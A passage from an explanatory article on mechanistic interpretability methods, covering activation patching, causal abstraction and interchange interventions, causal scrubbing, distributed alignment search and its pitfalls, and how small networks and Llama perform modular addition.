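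The second study came closer to the Goodfire example. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba, the "bridge", and the second to Scar. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered about half the questions correctly, and Yavuz used only the questions they got right by a clear enough margin. Yavuz then copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. A "flip" means the bridge then scores above the right answer.

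| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips with the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip it | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The models' written answers then began with the bridge on 9, 9 and 8 of the questions. Patching lowered the right answer's logit and raised the bridge's by a median of 4.1, so it did more than disrupt the right answer. Patching the same neurons on other two-step questions, with activations from those questions' own first steps, moved the margin by only 9 to 18% of its original size, compared with 152 to 189% on the neurons' own question.

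Part of the effect was still generic. Activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba also lowered the margin by 85 to 92% of its size. This was roughly half the effect of the matching activations, though the confidence intervals are wide. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Non-overlapping alternative groups were common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. It is plausible, because a small change can flip a nearly tied answer, and many small groups of neurons can produce such a change. A flip therefore partly reflects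 how close the decision was to begin with.

These studies are small, with one random control group per question, and they do not show whether Goodfire's 18 neurons would behave the same way. Yavuz searched for smaller groups only within the 12 selected neurons, so "smallest" means smallest among those. Replacing activations with values from similar prompts is still worth doing, because it takes little more work than zeroing them and it reversed the conclusion in the first study.

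## Tests of a stated algorithm

Ablation and patching can identify the components that matter for a behaviour without showing what those components compute. Suppose a network adds three digits, $a+b+c$, and ablating one group of neurons makes its answers wrong. The neurons might hold $a+b$, or $b+c$, or just $a$. Any of these would explain the errors. To choose between these accounts, a researcher has to put particular values into those neurons and see which account correctly predicts the new answer.

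### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a method on this idea. It rests on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. The method has three steps:

1. State the algorithm, including its intermediate variables. Here it might compute $S = a+b$ and then output $S+c$.
2. Propose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a place in the network. Say that $S$ corresponds to the activations at a location $L$. In practice researchers try many locations.
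3. Run an interchange intervention. Patch the activation at $L$ from a source input into a run on a base input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

For the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm normally outputs 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9, and swapping that value into the base run changes the algorithm's output to $9+3=12$. If the network also outputs 12 after the corresponding swap, the result for this pair is consistent with the hypothesis.

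One base-source pair is weak evidence, because different hypotheses about what $L$ contains can predict the same output. The table shows the predicted output for the base (1, 2, 3) with two different sources.

| What $L$ holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 7 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 10 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 13 |

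There are 1,000 possible inputs, which make a million pairs. If the network matches the algorithm on all of them, and passes the same test for the place that holds $c$, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

Real networks rarely agree on every pair, so researchers report the proportion on which they do, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

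Here $P$ is a set of base and source pairs, $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base after the swap, and $A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general account of the theory, uses IIA to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. On a yes-or-no task, guessing gives about 50%, so a score of 60% is poor.

IIA still compares outputs, but does so while the researcher controls an internal variable, so unlike a probe, it tests whether later layers use that variable. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences containing quantifiers and negations. The BERT-based network got 88% right and partly followed the structure of the algorithm that produced the labels, while the other got 46% right and showed no such structure.

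### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable produces the predicted new answer. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead describes a test that simultaneously makes every swap that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right. It then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Suppose a model takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and component C and the third number don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), replacing A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should then leave the output unchanged, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works back from the output, choosing at random among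 the replacements that the hypothesis allows, so one run can mix activations from dozens of inputs.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They scaled the score so that 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. According to the hypothesis, three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding a claim about where the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%, and adding one about the third head instead gave 84%. With both claims, the score fell to 72%. Each extra claim permits more swaps, so errors in the hypothesis have more chances to lower the score.

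The textbook account of the A B C A B circuit did worse. Researchers tested it in a two-layer attention-only model, on web text chosen so that continuing a repeated sequence often helps. The account, which has one early and one later head, recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the later head compare three consecutive tokens and use more of the first layer's output, and by accounting separately for three early heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The textbook account is therefore a reasonable start, but it leaves out most of what makes the behaviour work on ordinary text.

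A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. A hypothesis that specifies only that the output depends on the whole input permits no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses with similar detail. Errors can also cancel out, as in circuit scores, when a hypothesis omits heads that make the right answer less likely. The test also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever doing so would change the score most.

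Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later said in a review that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy ones, and that researchers should judge their techniques by performance on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on small models, and that an explanation of modular arithmetic had held up when tested with it.

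### Learning which direction to swap

Both methods need to know where a variable is, and it may not sit in any particular set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network reads two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are

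$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher assumes that $h_1$ holds the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping the first input should make the answer "true". But swapping $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network answers "false". The hypothesis seems to fail only because the researcher chose the wrong axes. If the researcher rotates the hidden space by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the coordinate for $x_1$ then gives 1.88, so the network answers "true".

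Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. Let the columns of $P$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the activation space assigned to a variable. The swap is then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. It copies the source along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of the base alone. Gradient descent adjusts $P$ until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

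Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks that read four objects $w, x, y, z$ and answer whether $(w=x)$ and $(y=z)$ are both true or both false. The natural algorithm computes the two equalities and compares them. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. An alternative algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, scored near 0.5. These results are the best of three runs and were scored on the training data, so they may overstate the method's performance.

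The description of a variable can be wrong even when the IIA is perfect. In a BERT model trained on sentence pairs such as "in a taxi" and "in a car", DAS found directions that seemed to encode whether one word entails the other, again with an IIA of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then found that these directions split almost perfectly into parts for the identities of the two words (0.97 to 0.98). The model had stored the words themselves, from which the entailment relation could be computed later. The equality directions in the other network did not split in this way, which is much better evidence that it had computed the relation itself.

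### The dispute over dormant pathways

Because DAS searches for directions that change the output, it may find one that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen. For a swap to work, the activation along the direction must differ between the base and the source, and later layers must respond to that difference. A learned direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts: a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but stays nearly constant on ordinary inputs.

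Their toy network copies a number $x$ to the output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The number plainly passes through $h_3$. Suppose we instead swap along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not include $h_3$, with base 1 and source 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\cdot 2+1=5$. The output matches the source, as if this direction carried the number, but only because the swap makes $h_2$ nonzero, and $h_2$ is zero on every ordinary input.

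Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for the signal that controls which of the two positions the name movers avoid, and swapped it between prompts that list the names in opposite orders. A removal of more than 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

| Part swapped, at the last token | Share of logit difference removed |
|---|---|
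| Whole activation of the layer 8 MLP | −8% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on its output. Swapping the whole activation slightly helped the model to give the right name, but swapping one direction within it removed nearly half the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, as the toy example would predict. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction learned in the residual stream faithful. A direction that they computed from the name movers' attention, without training it to change the output, also reduced the logit difference there, by 111.5%.

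As Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues disputes this interpretation, and its seven authors include all five inventors of DAS. A central difficulty is that "dormant" and "disconnected" can depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their toy network, where rotating the hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role that $h_3$ had. One could also describe the MLP as holding two real signals that normally cancel, and the swap as disturbing only one of them.

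They think this is unlikely in GPT-2, for two reasons. The equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate components. Their analysis also suggests that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, so the model would need cancelling signals almost everywhere. This plausibility argument doesn't settle what should count as a feature. But under either description, the MLP as a whole did not help to switch the names, so the 46.7% is not evidence that it normally carries the signal.

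### Why one direction can do more than the whole state

The residual stream result has an odd feature too, since the learned direction did more than the whole state that contains it. This is common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of language tasks, DAS has a median score two to three times that of swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a short calculation. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure. To a first approximation, swapping along a unit direction $d$ changes the output by

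$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

These effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of swapping everything, when summed over a full set of perpendicular directions. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others moves the output the opposite way.

For example, let $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$. Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it also moves the second coordinate, which the change of input leaves alone, not because it isolates the variable more cleanly. If $w$ is $(0,1)$ instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.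 This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe.

DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to pick such directions. In one small model that judges film reviews, intervening on a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. At most locations within the networks, standard DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole state, including at some locations where the whole-state swap had no significant effect.

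Researchers should therefore compare any learned direction with a swap of the whole state at the same place. Benchmarks such as MIB, which also compares learned directions with SAE latents, already report this baseline. By this standard, even the IOI direction in the residual stream overstates the signal, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole-state swap, though it may still identify the right variable.

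### Activations the network never produces

Interventions can create states that never occur in normal use, and dormant directions are only one case of this problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the ordinary states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found that three common methods shift the distribution of states away from the natural one: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS.

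The shift does not undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on later layers, but it can also produce the predicted output through the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues built a small network that chooses class A if any of three hidden units is active and class B otherwise. Adding the average difference between the classes to class B states makes the network choose A. But for one of the two class B states, the only unit active after this change is inactive on every natural input, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state can lead to a third class in some contexts, so a test in a single context could miss the problem.

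One remedy is to train DAS with a penalty that keeps each altered state close to the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural states without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, directions trained using only a version of this penalty also transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that staying close to natural states lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

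Researchers can also measure the shift and report it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes interventions on Gemma 3 that left activations almost parallel to the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and close to them in length (ratios of 0.91 to 1.10). Patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position, which disturbed the activations about as much, restored none. This is good evidence against general damage but weaker evidence against a dormant direction, because most activations from different natural runs already had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997. A small but important change along one unusual direction would barely affect the cosine similarity.

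### Alignment maps of unlimited power

DAS considers only rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, which translates activations into variables, can be any invertible function. They proved that some map then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm, on five assumptions:

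- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can compute the variable from that input by itself, and can translate each swap into an activation that produces the required output. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

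Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that such a map can often be learned. On the equality task, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS work. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores in all three layers, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network computes the equalities. With the most complex map, even an untrained network with random weights exceeded 80%. However, the non-linear maps stayed near 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still being too weak.

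They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm's intermediate variable was whether the names repeat in the order A B A B or A B B A. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached a perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A high IIA from a powerful map is therefore no evidence that the network runs the algorithm. In the 410-million-parameter model, by contrast, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

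Some of these maps fail on new data. The non-linear map's IIA was low when the test prompts used names absent from the training prompts. But the maps generalised to unseen prompts with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough to detect the problem. Restricting the map to linear functions removes the theorem's trivial matches, though several algorithms may still fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues (2025) found. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is reason to think the variables are encoded linearly. Otherwise researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this.

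The linear assumption has some support in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. This is a reason to try linear maps first, but it is weaker evidence about how language models work, because most searches so far have used methods that can find only linear representations.

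## Modular addition, a small case explained in full

Addition modulo $P$ means adding two whole numbers from 0 to $P-1$ and keeping the remainder after dividing by $P$, just as three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. When $P$ is 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run a network on all of them and test an explanation on every one. A language model accepts far too many prompts for this. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out an algorithm from its weights. Other researchers have since tested, qualified and extended their explanation.

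The network takes "a b =" as input and scores each possible answer $c$. It has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, which it soon memorised. It began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

### Addition as rotation

The proposed algorithm treats each number as an angle. For a frequency $k$, it places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. Adding two angles then adds the numbers modulo $P$, because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle. The network does this in three steps.

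1. The embedding, which encodes each input as a vector, turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a few values of $k$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities, where $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta$$

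3. The output weights use a third identity to compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate $c$, and add up the results over the frequencies.

A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

If $P=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, the sum is 8, so the answer is 1 modulo 7. With $k=1$, each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the last. The embedding gives $\cos 3w = -0.901$, $\sin 3w = 0.434$, $\cos 5w = -0.223$ and $\sin 5w = -0.975$. The identities in step 2 turn these into $\cos 8w = 0.62$ and $\sin 8w = 0.78$, which are the coordinates of the number 1, at 51.4 degrees. The first row of the table shows the scores from step 3, and the second repeats the calculation with $k=2$.

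| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. The second frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so different wrong answers score close to the right one, and the gap grows to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when $P$ is large. With $P=113$, a single frequency would leave a gap of about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

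### Four kinds of evidence

The first evidence is that the weights are periodic. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The attention weights, neuron activations and logits were periodic too. There would be no reason to expect this pattern in a network that merely stored a table of answers. But periodic weights don't show what the network does with the waves, and Nanda and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

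They then examined the matrix that maps the neurons to the logits. It consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, a single term in $a+b$, either $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. This is strong evidence that the network does not carry $a$ and $b$ separately all the way to the output. With five fitted coefficients, the formula from step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits across all inputs.

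The totals could fit the formula even if individual neurons behaved less regularly, so Nanda and colleagues also checked each neuron. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. The other 79 fit this description less well. The 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 influence the logits almost only through waves of that frequency. The five frequencies therefore run as largely separate calculations.

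The ablations test whether the network needs the waves, which the evidence so far does not show. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Larger changes gave the following results.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted expressions | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
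| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. (Nanda and colleagues also tracked two losses of this kind, restricted and excluded loss, during training.)

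Nanda and colleagues treat the improvements in the table as support for their explanation. The improvements do show that the discarded parts were not helping. But a perfectly faithful description would have the same loss as the network, not a lower one, so the network must also compute something that the formula leaves out. The explanation is weakest at step 2. The MLP uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and it isn't obvious how ReLU could multiply a cosine of $a$ by a cosine of $b$. The evidence shows that the products are there but doesn't fully explain how they arise.

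### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them start from the same circles but combine the two numbers differently. They call the algorithm described earlier the "clock" and this one the "pizza".

The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which gives a midpoint inside it:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right]$$

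All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. These regions look like slices of a pizza. The line's angle is half the angle of the answer, and the network can double it using absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. ReLU layers compute absolute values easily. The clock has to multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, which attention can do. For one frequency, the resulting logits are

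$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The two formulas favour the same answer but with different confidence. Four pairs of numbers add up to 1 modulo 7. With $k=1$, the right answer gets these logits:

| Pair | (4, 4) | (0, 1) | (3, 5) | (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

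The pizza algorithm is weak when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right.

This difference gives them a way to tell the algorithms apart. Let $L_{i,j}$ be the logit of the right answer for the inputs $i$ and $j$. Distance irrelevance is

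$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

which compares how much the logit varies among pairs with the same difference $d$ to how much it varies overall. It is low for a pizza, because the difference largely determines the logit. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, asks whether a small change to the embedding of $a$ affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of $b$. In a pizza it does, because the two embeddings matter only through their average. In a clock, the effect of changing one depends on the other.

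Zhong and colleagues applied both measures to two one-layer transformers. The first, which had ordinary attention like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, had a gradient symmetricity of 33% and a distance irrelevance of 0.85, which fits the clock. The second, whose attention weights were fixed to be equal across positions, had a gradient symmetricity of 99% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, which fits the pizza. When they trained many networks with attention rates between these extremes, they found a fairly sharp boundary between pizzas and clocks, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

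Many networks use neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had nearly perfect circles in their embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. The pizza algorithm shows that the original explanation may not hold for another network that does the same task equally well, though it doesn't refute that explanation for the original network.

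### How well the wrong formula fits

Zhong and colleagues also compared the two formulas in the network with fixed attention. After they isolated a circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a decent fit.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap on logits generated from the formulas rather than from trained networks. The clock and pizza formulas each explained 0.81 of the variance in the other's logits. The same figure can be calculated from the factor by which the formulas differ, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, whose average is about $2/\pi$ and whose average square is $1/2$. The share of the variance that either formula can explain in the other is the squared average divided by the average square, $(2/\pi)^2/(1/2)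 = 8/\pi^2 \approx 0.81$.

The 95% fit in the network from Nanda and colleagues is too good for a network that uses only the pizza algorithm. By the same arithmetic, though, a mixed network could reach 95% with about a quarter of its logit variance coming from the pizza algorithm. To rule out a mixture, a researcher needs a test on which the two formulas give different predictions.

Sager and colleagues used two such tests to find out whether different training methods lead to the same algorithm. Their networks added modulo 31 and had two hidden layers and no attention. Adding pizza terms to the clock formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.97 in every network. None of the networks used the pizza algorithm, although Zhong and colleagues had linked it to a lack of attention.

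The fitted clock formula gave the right answer for every pair held out of training, but it explained only 0.57 of the logit variance in Sager and colleagues' standard network, less than it explains in an artificial example of the pizza algorithm. The formula therefore matches the network's behaviour but leaves much of the computation undescribed. The unexplained part differed a lot between networks trained from different random starting weights (a correlation of 0.235), so Sager and colleagues see little evidence of a second algorithm shared by all the networks.

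### Later explanations of the same networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, so the networks use approximate groups instead.

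In the worked example, when $a+b$ is 1 modulo 7, the $k=1$ scores are positive for 0, 1 and 2, and the $k=2$ scores are positive for 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both groups, so the two frequencies together identify the answer.

McCracken and colleagues also give a better account of step 2, in which no single neuron has to multiply anything. A typical first-layer neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, and ReLU passes on only positive totals. The neuron is therefore most active when both numbers are near the peaks of its waves, and its output weights raise the scores of answers near the sum of those peaks. They tested this description on networks with one to four layers. In many of them, replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy intact, though deeper transformer layers needed more complicated waves.

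They also prove that a network needs only on the order of $\log n$ frequencies to add modulo $n$ with a comfortable margin. For $n=113$, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of its own value. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies, which is close to this number.

This explanation covers both the clock and the pizza, but it doesn't identify which one a network uses, so it can't be used to predict whether the network will do worse on numbers on opposite sides of the circle. McCracken and colleagues don't know why extra layers or trainable embeddings make a network use fewer frequencies, and they ask whether networks might be learning something that researchers have missed. They also conjecture that the same idea applies to other kinds of group multiplication, for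 which researchers have proposed competing explanations.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how neurons that are individually unreliable produce a clean answer together. It studies a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron has one frequency and one phase, a shift that sets where its wave peaks. Its output contains the useful term $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ and two others that depend on its phase. With enough neurons, the phases spread evenly round the circle, so the other terms cancel while the useful ones add up. The paper calls this majority voting.

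The cancellation leaves smaller false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, because each neuron's output also contains the factor $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$, which is similar to the pizza algorithm's. For $3+5$ modulo 7, the formula gives the correct answer, 1, a score of 2.5, the false candidates 3 and 6 a score of 0.75, and the rest a score of −1, up to a common scale.

They tested how the network depends on ReLU by replacing it after training. ReLU is half of $x + |x|$, and if the phases are balanced, the $x$ parts should cancel. With $|x|$ or $x^2$ in place of ReLU, a network that adds modulo 23 still got every sum right. With $x$ or $x^3$, accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing. This is good evidence for the explanation, because most others would not predict that such different functions could replace ReLU without reducing accuracy. The proof of the formula assumes that every frequency is present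 and that the activation is $x^2$, so it doesn't apply directly to a transformer with five frequencies. The formula refines the explanation of pizza-like networks but doesn't change the explanation of the clock.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the clock to multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and more complicated algorithm. Nguyen points out that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply $3 = 3^1$ by $5 = 3^5$, add the exponents to get 6. Since $3^6$ is 1 modulo 7, the answer is 1, which is the remainder when 15 is divided by 7.

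Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and sorted the numbers by their exponents before looking for waves. Four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons had over 85% of their energy at a single frequency, compared with none when the numbers were in their ordinary order. This result corrects the earlier reading of multiplication and supports the original explanation of addition, since the same method works once the numbers are in a suitable order. The evidence is weaker than it is for addition because Nguyen reports no ablations. About 80% of the networks trained from different starting weights used this mechanism.

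### Addition in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate round a circle of 12, which had been a natural guess because language models also store months and weekdays on circles.

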